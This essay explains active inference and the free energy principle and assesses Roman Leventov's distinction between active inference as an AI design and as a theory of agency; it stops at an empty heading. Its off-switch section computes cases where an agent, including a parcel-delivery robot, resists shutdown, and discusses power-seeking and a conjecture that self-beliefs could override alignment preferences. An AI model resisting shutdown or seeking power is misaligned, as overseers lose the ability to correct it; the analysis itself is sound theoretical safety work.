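# Roman Leventov on Active Inference as an AI Architecture and as a General Theory of Agency

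## What active inference is and how it chooses actions

Active inference is a theory of perception, planning and action that grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world and acts so that the outcomes it expects match the outcomes it prefers. Neuroscientists use the theory to explain brains, and some engineers now want to use it to build robots and other AI systems. In 2022, Roman Leventov argued on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, that active inference is both a design for AI systems and a general account of what agents are. Evaluating his argument requires understanding some of how the theory works and distinguishing it from the free energy principle, the more abstract claim behind it.

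### The free energy principle

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or an animal. De Vries (2026) states in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that, under suitable assumptions, one can describe such a system as if it minimises a quantity called variational free energy. This description can hold for a cell even if the cell doesn't compute anything.

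*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from physics, with an equation in which every variable changes through a regular flow plus random noise. Noise alone would scatter the variables without limit. If a thing persists, its states must keep returning to a characteristic range, as a person's body temperature keeps returning to about 37 °C, and there is a stable probability distribution over that range. The surprise of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability. Part of the system's flow circulates among equally probable states, and the rest offsets the noise by moving the system towards more probable, less surprising states.

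To talk about a "thing," we need a border between it and everything else. Friston and his collaborators define this border using a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket, which is the set of sensory and active states through which a system and its environment influence each other. Someone who knew all the blanket states would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. For an electric heater with a controller, the thermometer reading is a sensory state, the switch is an active state, the room's temperature is an external state, and whatever the controller stores in memory is an internal state.

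Internal and external states affect each other through the Markov blanket, so they become correlated. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022), in the standard textbook *Active Inference*, compare this to two pendulums that hang from the same beam and synchronize. Because the internal states carry information about the external ones, the theory's proponents interpret them as something like beliefs. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues think this interpretation stretches the Markov blanket well beyond its formal origins. They argue that any metaphysical conclusion needs extra premises and depends mostly on them.

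Friston and colleagues liken the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, which a physicist can use to compute a ball's path but not to learn how to throw it. They accept that nobody could falsify the free energy principle as a piece of mathematics, and even call it "(almost) tautological", which critics hold against it. Researchers make testable claims when they commit to a particular model of a particular system.

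Active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) treats simple, reflex-like action as a direct corollary of the free energy principle but describes planning as an "additional move". So a reader could fully accept the principle and still doubt the planning rule.

### The agent's model and its beliefs

The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce its observations. In the simplest case it has two parts: a prior P(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s before the agent observes anything, and a likelihood P(o|s), which gives the probability of observation o in state s.

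Parr, Pezzulo and Friston illustrate it with a person who is 90% sure that the object in front of her is an apple and thinks there is a 10% chance it is a frog. The object jumps. In her model, frogs jump with probability 0.81 and apples with probability 0.01, so the overall probability of a jump is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Bayes' rule divides the frog's share, 0.081, by that total, so she is now 90% sure that the object is a frog. The surprise of the jump is −ln 0.09, or about 2.4 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

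With two hypotheses this takes a line of arithmetic. A realistic model has so many combinations of hidden states that no agent could add them all up. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The agent takes a distribution Q(s) from some simple family as its provisional belief, and adjusts it until the variational free energy F is as low as it can get:

F = KL[Q(s) || P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

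KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of ln Q(s) − ln P(s|o), weighted by Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln P(o), is the surprise, so F can never fall below the surprise, which is why people call free energy a bound on surprise. The agent cannot compute the exact posterior P(s|o), but F can be rewritten using only Q, the prior and the likelihood. If the person in the example still gave "apple" a 90% probability after the jump, her F would be about 4.2 nats. Moving to the correct posterior would lower it to 2.4 nats, which equals the surprise.

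Perception can do no more than this because the jump has already happened, but action can change what comes next. Someone who senses he is overheating lowers F a little by forming an accurate belief about it, then lowers the surprise by opening a window.

### Preferences in place of rewards

That last step works only if the model assigns a low probability to this person overheating, however hot the day is. Active inference ensures this with prior preferences, a probability distribution over future states or observations that serves as the agent's goals. For example, a fish's model assigns a high probability to being in water. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston call this an "optimism bias" and concede that it looks strange to people from reinforcement learning, where beliefs and values are separate.

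Reinforcement learning means training or designing an agent to maximise a numerical reward. In its classical form, the agent learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each state and heads for the states where it expects the most. Active inference can partly be translated into these terms, since the logarithm of a preferred outcome's probability can serve as its reward.

For an organism, the preferences describe the conditions under which it stays alive, so survival is among its goals from the start. This differs from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, a robot that delivers post and one that inspects bridges have different goals, but neither can do its job if it is switched off. An engineer can leave survival out of a machine's prior preferences, in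 which case any tendency towards self-preservation would have to arise as a means to something else.

### How the agent scores a plan

Variational free energy depends on observations the agent already has, so it cannot rank plans whose results lie in the future. For that, active inference uses expected free energy, G. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, define it over whole trajectories. For a single step it comes to this:

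G(plan) = KL[Q(s|plan) || P(s|C)] + E_Q[H(P(o|s))]

Here s is the future state of the world and o is the future observation. Q(s|plan) is the agent's forecast of the state if it follows the plan. C stands for the agent's preferences, and P(s|C) is the distribution over states that they define. P(o|s) is the likelihood from the generative model. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if the outcome is certain and 0.69 nats for a fair coin. E_Q is the average over states, weighted by the forecast Q.

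The first term, risk, is the distance between what the agent forecasts and what it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how uninformative its observations would be even if it knew the state. A lower G is better. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the ambiguity term makes the agent act like someone who has lost his keys at night and searches first under the streetlight, where he will be able to tell whether he has found them.

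Take the heater again. Its designer sets the prior preferences at 0.9 for a warm room and 0.1 for a cold one. According to the generative model, heating gives a warm room with probability 0.8, and doing nothing gives one with probability 0.3. The thermometer is perfect, so ambiguity is zero and only risk counts:

G(heat) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04 nats

G(do nothing) = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03 nats

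The controller heats. Suppose that running the heater disturbed the thermometer and made its two possible readings equally likely, while doing nothing left it accurate. (The likelihood would then depend on the plan as well as the state.) Ambiguity would add 0.69 nats to the heating plan, for a total of about 0.74, and the controller would still heat.

It would win by less, though. The agent turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of −G for each plan and rescaling the results to sum to one. With these numbers, heating gets about 73% with the good thermometer and 57% with the bad one. The agent can then carry out the most probable plan.

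A third plan, using a stronger heater that is certain to make the room warm, shows how active inference differs from reward maximisation. Its risk is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, which is higher than the weaker heater's 0.04. An agent that earned more reward for warmth than for cold would pick the stronger heater. The active inference agent tries to match the designer's distribution, which includes a 10% chance of cold. If the designer had set the probability of warm to 0.99, the stronger heater would have had the lower risk. Whoever sets prior preferences therefore specifies how often each outcome should occur, as well as which outcome is better.

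Comparing two plans for a heater takes very little computation, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Four possible actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences, so practical systems have to search selectively.

### The formula is not unique

The literature contains several versions of expected free energy, and not all of them are equivalent. Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2026). The heater example used the first, risk over states plus ambiguity. A similar version measures risk over observations instead, so the preferences are about the thermometer reading rather than the room's actual temperature.

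Another version adds information gain to "pragmatic value", the degree to which the plan is expected to bring preferred observations. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston illustrate why an agent needs both with a man who wants an espresso. His town has two good cafés, one open only on weekdays and the other only at weekends. If he has forgotten what day it is, his best first move is to look at a calendar, even though that brings him no coffee. The remaining version combines the entropy of the forecast states with an "expected energy" term.

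If every state produces its own unmistakable observation, as with the perfect thermometer, all four give the same number. Champion and colleagues show that, in general, risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the information-gain version, and risk over states plus ambiguity equals the energy version. They also show that the first pair is a lower bound on the second. These results assume that the preferred distribution links states to observations exactly as the generative model does.

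The assumption also causes a problem. Suppose a thermometer is right only 60% of the time, and a designer wants it to read "warm" 80% of the time. Even a room that was always warm would produce that reading only 60% of the time, so no distribution over room temperatures can produce the desired readings. Champion and colleagues work through a case with these numbers and get "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Each version still gives a workable planner on its own, but a designer cannot move freely from one to another. There is also a gap in the foundations. The version from which the other three follow, as equalities or bounds, is supported only by its intuitive appeal, while the state-based version has a derivation but yields just one of the other three.

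An active inference agent can also plan without expected free energy. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) sets out to separate active inference from the free energy principle, which he says are usually conflated. His agent treats future states and observations as hidden variables, just like past states, and infers them all together by minimising a single divergence. For perception, this divergence is the ordinary variational free energy, while for action it differs from one form of expected free energy by an entropy term. Kenny's construction is good evidence that an engineer can use the core of active inference without adopting the physics of the free energy principle.

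### Two roads to the same theory

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston present two ways of arriving at active inference, which Leventov uses in his own distinction. Their chapter 2, "The Low Road to Active Inference", starts with the idea that the brain is an inference engine. This idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference in the nineteenth century. They then ask how a creature with limited resources could do this inference, settle on the variational approximation, and extend it from perception to action and then to planning. The low road mainly explains how an agent works.

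Chapter 3, "The High Road to Active Inference", starts from the premise that a living thing must stay within a small set of states, as a fish must stay in water, or cease to be what it is. The chapter then uses the Markov blanket and the physics of steady states to conclude that whatever persists must keep its surprise low. It introduces free energy as the quantity that an organism can actually minimise. The argument is meant to explain why agents behave as they do, but it applies far more widely because it doesn't depend on having a brain. In the preface, Friston even entertains the view that particles, as well as living things, engage in active inference simply by existing.

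## Leventov's distinction between an AI design and a theory of agency

Leventov is an independent researcher who writes about intelligence, agency and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He published two short LessWrong posts on active inference in 2022, and in the second he partly answers a question he left open in the first.

### The July post

The first post, of 26 July 2022, was meant to interest alignment researchers in active inference, which Leventov thought they seldom mentioned. It mainly claims that minimising expected free energy is the same as instrumental convergence. Active inference does not specify how far ahead an agent should plan. Leventov suggests that the natural period is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI could be endless. Expected free energy over an endless future has no finite value, so the agent cannot minimise it, but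 it can keep improving by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans better. He concludes from this that the two ideas are the same, presumably because those abilities would help with almost any goal.

In the same post, Leventov wrote that he didn't understand what Parr, Pezzulo and Friston meant in their textbook by calling active inference "normative". They use the word because, on their account, everything in the behaviour of living things follows a single imperative, to minimise surprise. Leventov thought this claim was a tautology, unless it was an ordinary scientific statement that organisms minimise free energy in order to survive. He later added a link there to his second post, of 16 November 2022, in which he argues that people use "active inference" for two different things.

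The November post seems to have started no debate. LessWrong's reference page on the subject, *Free Energy Principle*, lists no comments for the post. However, the text of that page, which Leventov last edited in May 2023, includes the same distinction.

### Two things with one name

As an architecture, active inference is a design for an AI agent that forms its beliefs by variational Bayesian inference and also uses inference to plan and control its actions. Its goals are a probability distribution over future observations or hidden states. Leventov compares this design directly with reinforcement learning and with Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence, in which an agent uses a learned model of the world to find actions with a low predicted cost. Another rival is Gato, a single neural network that DeepMind trained to play video games, caption images and control a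 robot arm.

As a theory of agency, active inference describes what any agent is, whatever it is built from. Leventov holds that such a theory must be physical and normative. It must rest on the physics of the environments agents live in, which is nearly always statistical mechanics, and it must provide the ideal that agents should strive for and measure themselves against.

That is his answer to the July puzzle, but the textbook seems to use "normative" in a milder sense, for models that start from first principles and derive as much behaviour as possible from them. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) bases the imperative on survival and returns to the example of the fish that has to stay in water. The example shows what a fish must do to survive, but it doesn't show that survival is an ideal for agents in general, and Leventov offers no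 separate argument for that step.

He also thinks the two readings differ in what an experiment could show. He considers the claim that human brains implement the architecture a philosophical position that no experiment could refute. For anyone who accepts the theory, it is trivial that human behaviour conforms to it, since humans are agents. The theory itself could turn out to be false, but only for someone who accepts ethical naturalism, the view that facts about what is good or right are natural facts. Even then, he says, testing it would be very hard and might take millions of years of evolution.

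His verdict on brains looks too strong. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that once a researcher has specified a generative model for a problem, active inference makes specific empirical predictions. For example, they link the brain's confidence in its plans to dopamine activity. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a hypothesis in which the motor system sends predictions of what the body will feel, instead of commands, and reflexes make those predictions come true. Neuroscientists could show that either idea is wrong. A supporter could then propose another way for the brain to implement the architecture, which may be what Leventov has in mind.

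Active inference also has rivals as a theory of agency. Leventov names a 2018 proposal by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who single out the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. He also suggests maximal coding rate reduction, a principle for learning representations that keep each class of data compact and spread different classes apart. This is the weaker example, because its developers do not present it as a theory of agency and it has more to do with sorting data than with acting. But Leventov lists ReduNets, the neural networks they derive from the principle, among the rival architectures, so he evidently doesn't think active inference is the only idea that offers both an AI architecture and a theory of agency.

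### From the theory to the choice of a design

Leventov uses the distinction to work out what accepting the theory would commit an engineer to. He does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers should compare designs by the properties they want the finished system to have.
2. A theory of agency is the most general description of the properties that agents should have. Anyone who accepts active inference as that theory can score designs by how well they conform to it.
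3. On that score the active inference design is "unbeatable", because the design and the theory have the same mathematics.
4. Engineers may want more from a system than conformity to a general theory.
5. Another design could conform to the theory and also supply the extra. Leventov's example of an extra is a say in where prior preferences come from. The theory in its most general form leaves their source open, and in a narrower form the agent acquires them by inference, like any other belief.
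6. So an engineer can accept the theory and still have good reason to build something else.

The conclusion is right that accepting active inference as a general theory of agency doesn't commit anyone to building AI with the active inference design. Similarly, every aircraft obeys the laws of aerodynamics, but that doesn't settle whether an airline should buy helicopters. If another design can do better by the theory's own standard, there is even less reason to think that accepting the theory requires building this one.

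### How well the textbook's two roads fit

Leventov identifies the architecture with the textbook's low road and the theory with its high road, but the match is loose. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston present the roads as complementary routes to a single theory of how living things behave. The low road leads them to a "process theory", an account of how neurons carry out the inference. That account is an empirical claim about brains, while an AI architecture is a design that engineers can choose whether to use. Leventov keeps the low road's methods and drops the claim about brains.

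The high road is closer to what Leventov wants because it concerns what a thing must do to persist. But the textbook is mainly about living organisms, and he needs a standard that also applies to AI systems. His distinction doesn't need the textbook's support, but the two roads are poor evidence that the textbook already makes it.

### What "unbeatable" could mean

The claim that the design and the theory share their mathematics needs qualifying. The high road gives a reason to minimise variational free energy, but the design ranks plans by expected free energy. This requires a further assumption, and Champion and colleagues showed that expected free energy has versions that are not all equivalent. A plan that scores well on one version may score badly on another, so someone has to decide which formula belongs to the theory before calling any design unbeatable by the theory's standard.

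Even with an agreed formula for scoring plans, an agent still has to find the best one. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston accept that organisms have to approximate, so their inference isn't guaranteed to be optimal. The same is true of computers. An agent that has time to score only a thousand of its million possible plans may choose one far worse than the best. A reinforcement learning system trained on the task might go straight to a plan with lower expected free energy without computing that quantity, which would make it the better agent by the theory's own standard.

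With unlimited computing power, an active inference agent would find the best-scoring plan, but other designs could score equally well. A cheap thermostat that heats whenever the room is cold would make the same choice as the controller in the earlier example. This helps Leventov's argument, which depends on other designs being able to conform.

It also raises the question of how much an engineer can learn from the standard. Lundh (2026), in *Book review*, quotes the textbook's claim that all creatures minimise variational free energy and yet sometimes behave in opposite ways, because they have different generative models. He discusses the case of a dark room, where humans would turn on the light to see what is there, whereas some animals have evolved to live in caves. Both conform to the theory, so an engineer would need some other reason to copy one rather than the other.

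Engineers can rank designs by fixing a generative model and a set of preferences, then scoring every design against them. That is how heating came out ahead of doing nothing. But much of the ranking then depends on the preferences, which the general theory does not supply. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences or how the choice affects the agent. They consider hard and soft goals, each with and without intermediate goals. All four options fit within active inference, which supports Leventov's view that engineers have to consider more than whether a design conforms to active inference.

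### An off-switch as a test

In November Leventov restated his July claim more strongly, writing that normative active inference "exactly equals instrumental convergence". A simple example with an off-switch shows that the claim is wrong as stated.

Suppose that people try to shut down an AI agent, which can either resist or allow it. If it resists, it will still be running afterwards with probability 0.9. If it allows the shutdown, that probability is 0.1. The observations leave no doubt about which outcome has occurred, so only risk counts. Let the agent's prior preferences be 0.9 for running and 0.1 for being off:

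G(resist) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 nats

G(allow) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76 nats

The agent resists the shutdown. If we swap its preferences so that being off gets 0.9, the scores swap too and it allows the shutdown. If each outcome gets 0.5, the two plans tie at about 0.37 nats. The agent follows the same rule in all three cases, but the rule favours survival only in the first.

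*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contains a similar theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that applies to many kinds of agents. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, can predict its later choices and doesn't care about tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent reliably prevents its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to follow from staying on, and reliably causes it if it prefers what it expects to follow from being off.

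The example is a little unfair to Leventov, though, because instrumental convergence is about the means to a goal, and this agent either has survival as a goal or doesn't. The agent also has no task and looks only one step ahead.

The best defence of his claim uses an agent with a task, such as a delivery robot that has no preference about whether it is running. Its only preference is for the day's parcel to arrive, with probability 0.9, and it always delivers the parcel if it is running. Resisting shutdown leads to a delivery with probability 0.9 and allowing it with probability 0.1, so the scores are again 0 and 1.76 nats, and the robot resists in order to deliver the parcel. If it instead plans ten days ahead, with one parcel a day and the same independent preference about each, and a shutdown on the first morning would be permanent, the gap between the two plans grows to about 17.6 nats.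 A longer horizon therefore gives the robot a stronger reason to resist shutdown, much as Leventov's July argument would suggest.

Many useful tasks are like this, because the agent has to keep functioning to complete them. Designers might also copy living things and include survival among the agent's preferences. In either case, minimising expected free energy would often produce the behaviour predicted by people who worry about instrumental convergence.

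Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, offer more formal support. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and maximises expected reward. They recast its planning as minimising expected free energy, and argue that such agents seek power for two reasons. Power helps them secure future reward, and power-seeking also follows directly from maximising empowerment, roughly an agent's capacity to influence its own future. This is strong evidence about one kind of agent, but AIXI pursues reward over a long future, so it resembles the delivery robot more than the agent that prefers to be off.

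Two other attempts are less convincing. Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, a post that credits discussions with Leventov, treats gaining power as reducing the unpredictability of whatever the agent doesn't control. On this view, a chess player who could read her opponent's mind would have reached the limit of power. But a prisoner in solitary confinement can predict her days very well and has almost no power. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, sorts the usual instrumental goals under two drives, curiosity and empowerment. For example, he places resource acquisition under empowerment and self-preservation under both. He includes both drives in the agent's objective from the start, so it is not surprising that the agent pursues these goals. He concedes that his definition of agency has "rather weak formal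 grounds".

Researchers also disagree about what instrumental convergence includes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how rational agents would behave if their desires were random. He finds several biases, including one towards preserving their desires and one towards choices that leave less to chance. The heater controller went against the second bias when it passed over the heater that was certain to warm the room. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects goal preservation altogether, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal has not failed to take a necessary means to any goal it has. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may have little predictive use because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power. It is hard to see how one formula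 could exactly equal a thesis whose content is so disputed.

In a LessWrong comment, Leventov described the relation more loosely, writing that active inference "wields instrumental convergence" in the service of self-evidencing, an agent's effort to remain what it is. A defensible version of his claim is that minimising expected free energy tends to produce instrumental convergence in agents that plan far ahead and have preferences that depend on their own survival.

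### What the two readings imply for alignment

Leventov draws no conclusions about alignment in the November post, but some follow from his distinction. If active inference is one architecture among several, engineers should consider safety when comparing it with the others, and they can choose a different design if active inference agents prove hard to control. If active inference is also the correct theory of agency, changing the design offers less protection, because the pressures the theory describes would affect any agent. The designers would still have some control through the agent's preferences, as the off-switch example shows.

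In July, Leventov did not know whether an artificial general intelligence would have to be an active inference agent. He thought unconstrained reinforcement learning would probably produce one. Developers might penalise a system during training for approaching that form, but he didn't see how they could unless they had already given it explicit probabilistic models. He also wondered about including humans in an AI's Markov blanket, so that it could perceive the world only by talking to people.

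Leventov's most unusual worry is that an AI with a prior belief that it is a free energy minimiser might in some situations favour that belief over the "alignment" priors its developers gave it. The developers wouldn't need to give it this belief, since a sufficiently intelligent agent could form it by reading about active inference, or perhaps without reading anything.

Put that way, it isn't clear why the two would conflict. An agent that gives being off a preferred probability of 0.9 minimises expected free energy by allowing the shutdown, so it could know exactly what it is and still cooperate. The belief would need more content to do harm. For example, the AI might read that free energy minimisers persist and conclude that it will probably keep running. In many designs this would be just a forecast, but an active inference agent's goals are probability distributions over future states,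 so a forecast about itself might become a goal. If the preferred probability of running rose from 0.1 to anything above 0.5, the agent in the off-switch example would start to favour resisting shutdown.

Whether this could happen depends on how the agent gets its preferences. If it acquires them by inference, as in the narrower version of the theory that Leventov describes, something it reads could change them. If its designers fix the preferences and keep them separate from what it learns, its reading can't change them, though the delivery robot could still resist in order to deliver its parcels. Leventov reports no experiment with either kind of agent, so his worry is a conjecture, but it gives engineers a reason to want control over where an agent's preferences come from.

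## Whether active inference works as a general theory of agency

A general theory of agents is worth having only if people can learn something new about agents from it. The fullest argument over whether active inference meets this standard took place on LessWrong in early 2023. Steven Byrnes, who has a background in physics and studies the brain to help make advanced AI safe, attacked the theory's foundations in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Within days, Leventov answered him section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023).

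### What the theory rules out

Byrnes's first complaint is that the free energy principle is a tautology. He reads it as following from the premise that a thing regulates itself and keeps its body intact, so anyone can derive its consequences from that premise without mentioning free energy. He doesn't object to all tautologies. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, is also a logical truth, but physicists would keep running into it even if they tried to avoid it. Byrnes had never run into the free energy principle this way.

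He also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by imagining a very simple thing that maintains itself without behaving that way. For example, people often write that organisms learn a model of their surroundings in order to minimise free energy. But the principle would still apply to an organism whose surroundings never varied, and that organism would have nothing to learn. Learning must therefore depend on some further fact about the organism.

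Leventov agrees that the free energy principle is a tautology but denies that active inference is one. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he says active inference adds two assumptions to the principle, that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it chooses actions by expected free energy. In his reply to Byrnes, he criticises much of the literature for obscuring these added assumptions, and prefers to treat active inference as merely inspired by the principle.

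Byrnes then asked for an example of something that maintains itself, and so falls under the principle, but is not an active inference agent. He would have guessed a room with a mechanical thermostat and a heater. Leventov had already said that this was an active inference agent, and he gave no other example. Leventov agreed that the label was unhelpful for a thermostat, but said it was no more incorrect than calling a group a semigroup. In algebra, a group is a semigroup that meets further conditions, and Leventov thinks simple feedback control is likewise a special case of active inference.

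The comparison doesn't meet Byrnes's demand, because mathematicians can easily name things that are not semigroups. The whole numbers under subtraction are one example, since (5 − 3) − 1 is 1 and 5 − (3 − 1) is 3. Leventov needs a similar example of something that is not an active inference agent. His two assumptions ought to provide one, since a metal coil that moves when the room cools does not forecast anything. But he also says it matters little whether an agent represents its beliefs about the future or just acts them out. If acting them out is enough, almost any regulator qualifies, and active inference is nearly as empty as the principle. If the agent has to represent them, the theory has content but excludes many things that maintain themselves.

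Byrnes thinks this distinction is essential. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather makes predictions in the ordinary sense, while a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in a very strained sense. Later in 2023, Friston and several collaborators similarly distinguished a thermostat, which merely reacts, from an insect, which might plan by considering the consequences of its actions. If only planners are active inference agents in the full sense, then a thermostat is not one, and Byrnes's example is valid.

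### Deriving the planning rule from physics

Da Costa and colleagues try to derive the planning rule from physics, which would spare Leventov from adding assumptions about planning. They treat the agent and its environment as one random process and ask how probable each plan is, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. They assume that the possible histories are countable and that the agent is "precise", meaning that the full path of the external states fixes exactly what the agent observes and does. Two terms in the formula then cancel, and the negative logarithm of a plan's probability equals its expected free energy. The agent is therefore most likely to follow the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

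The assumption of precision comes from an earlier paper, *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022). Barp, Da Costa and colleagues wanted to distinguish people from small particles, which the same equations could otherwise describe. They assume that a person's behaviour is deterministic given the environment, whereas a particle is pushed about by random collisions.

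The derivation is short and the algebra works, but it involves preferences only because Da Costa and colleagues interpret one of its terms that way. The formula compares two probability distributions over what will happen, one given that the agent follows a particular plan and the other given its history alone. They call the second distribution the agent's preferences. Someone with chronic insomnia will probably lie awake tonight, so on this interpretation she prefers to lie awake. Such a distribution may describe her very well, but it doesn't give her an ideal to strive for, which Leventov wanted from a theory of agency.

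Precision also makes the ambiguity term in expected free energy zero, because if the external path fixes every observation, nothing about the observations remains uncertain once the path is known. The exact result therefore lacks the term that explained why a man would look for his keys under the streetlight. The term returns if the agent uses a coarser model of the world, as any real agent must, but then the proof no longer applies exactly. Physics gives some support to the part of the rule about risk, but much less to the full rule.

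### Is reinforcement learning a special case?

Da Costa and colleagues say that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like some active inference agent. Leventov goes further and gives this as a reason to prefer active inference as the general theory. He says that reinforcement learning is a limiting case of active inference, but not the reverse.

Leventov relies on a diagram by Barp and colleagues that shows what is left of expected free energy when parts of it are removed. Removing the ambiguity term leaves an agent that only tries to match its forecasts to its preferences. This gives maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks reward while keeping its behaviour as varied as it can. Removing the value of gaining information leaves expected utility, which classical reinforcement learning maximises. Removing the preferences but keeping the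 information gain produces a curious agent that chooses actions as a scientist might choose experiments.

A defender of the free energy principle who commented on Byrnes's post saw reinforcement learning and the free energy approach as more equal. The commenter said that one can translate either kind of agent into the other, given a suitable reward function and method of inference. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward for each combination of action and outcome, and the free energy approach starts from how often each combination occurs. Someone who knows the reward should use reinforcement learning, while someone who has only watched the agent behave may do better with the free energy approach.

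Reinforcement learning can copy the heater controller's behaviour, though less naturally, if rewards can depend on actions as well as outcomes. Rewards for warm and cold rooms alone could not reproduce the controller's choice of the weaker heater, but a designer could get the same choice by adding a penalty for switching on the stronger one.

Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which a tiny change in the rewards is enough. An agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze and has two moves. One of the upper arms pays 1,000 dollars per move and the other costs 1,000, and a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. The active inference agent visits the cue and then collects the money. They say a reward maximiser would have no idea where to go first, because every location has an expected reward of zero.

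But their reward maximiser is oddly short-sighted. An agent that added up the rewards from both moves would never begin by staying in the middle. It would expect 1,000 dollars from visiting the cue first and the same from gambling on an arm, since a wrong guess would reveal where the money was. If it counted the loss as 1,001 dollars, the gamble would be worth only 999.50 dollars and it would go to the cue. Da Costa and colleagues make a similar adjustment and get the behaviour of the active inference agent. They object that nobody can say whether the right figure is 1,001 or 1,005, and that the choice could have unexpected effects in a complex environment. That is a fair practical point, but designers who specify an active inference agent's prior preferences face a similar problem.

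### Mechanisms and general concepts

Byrnes would rather describe each system by its actual mechanism. He asks what would happen if a thermostat's spring were a bit sticky, or if two thermostats both had to call for heat before the heater came on. People who think about feedback control can answer easily, but he bets that people who think of the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature would struggle. He makes the same point about an imaginary lizard whose brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm. Leventov first replied that this description was imposed on the lizard just as much as active inference was. He had overlooked that Byrnes was stipulating the mechanism, and then conceded that in such a case the mechanism gives the more precise account.

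Leventov's better argument is about AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. In his reply, he notes that the first artificial general intelligence might be a reinforcement learning agent, a system like LeCun's, or a swarm. The concept of reward suits only some of these designs, while active inference's concept of a goal could in principle apply to all of them.

Byrnes says that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could answer any question about what it would do without deciding what it believes. This is true, but engineers train large neural networks without knowing in detail what algorithms result, so they often can't predict behavior this way. Leventov is right that they need concepts that don't depend on the mechanism. He still has to show that active inference's concepts help people predict something they would otherwise have missed.

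Byrnes thinks the brain needs partly separate algorithms for belief and action, because an agent finds out what it should have predicted when a prediction fails, but not what it should have done when an action fails. He also thinks that putting beliefs and desires in one framework makes wishful thinking harder to avoid, and that people mostly do avoid it. For example, he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash.

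Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, draws the opposite lesson in his interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He thinks active inference predicts that people will have some trouble distinguishing what they expect from what they hope for, and that this could explain many biases that psychologists usually list separately. Neither man offers measurements, but evidence could show that a theory predicting how people's goals bias their beliefs is wrong.

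### Neurons that played Pong

Byrnes also said that he had yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. Leventov answered by citing DishBrain, an experiment that Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). They grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, so if they act to make their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues reported learning within five minutes, which they did not see in control conditions.

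Leventov argued that neuroscientists cannot explain a uniform culture of neurons by appealing to specialised regions or pathways, because it has none. He added that simulating every neuron was not a realistic alternative, since this had failed even for a worm with 302 neurons. He concluded that an explanation would need something like active inference.

A commenter on his reply suspected that the results were "statistical spin". By the commenter's reading, the cultures averaged about one hit per rally and did only slightly better in minutes 6 to 20 than in the first five. The paddle also seemed to cover almost half the screen. A paddle that hit the ball by chance half the time would average one hit before missing, so an average of about one is unimpressive. The cultures might still have improved, since Kagan and colleagues compared them with controls, but the improvement would be small.

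Leventov then admitted that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. He also accepted that, at this scale, nobody could distinguish active inference from maximum entropy reinforcement learning without a reward. So even a large effect would have given little reason to prefer his theory to its closest rival.

### Language models

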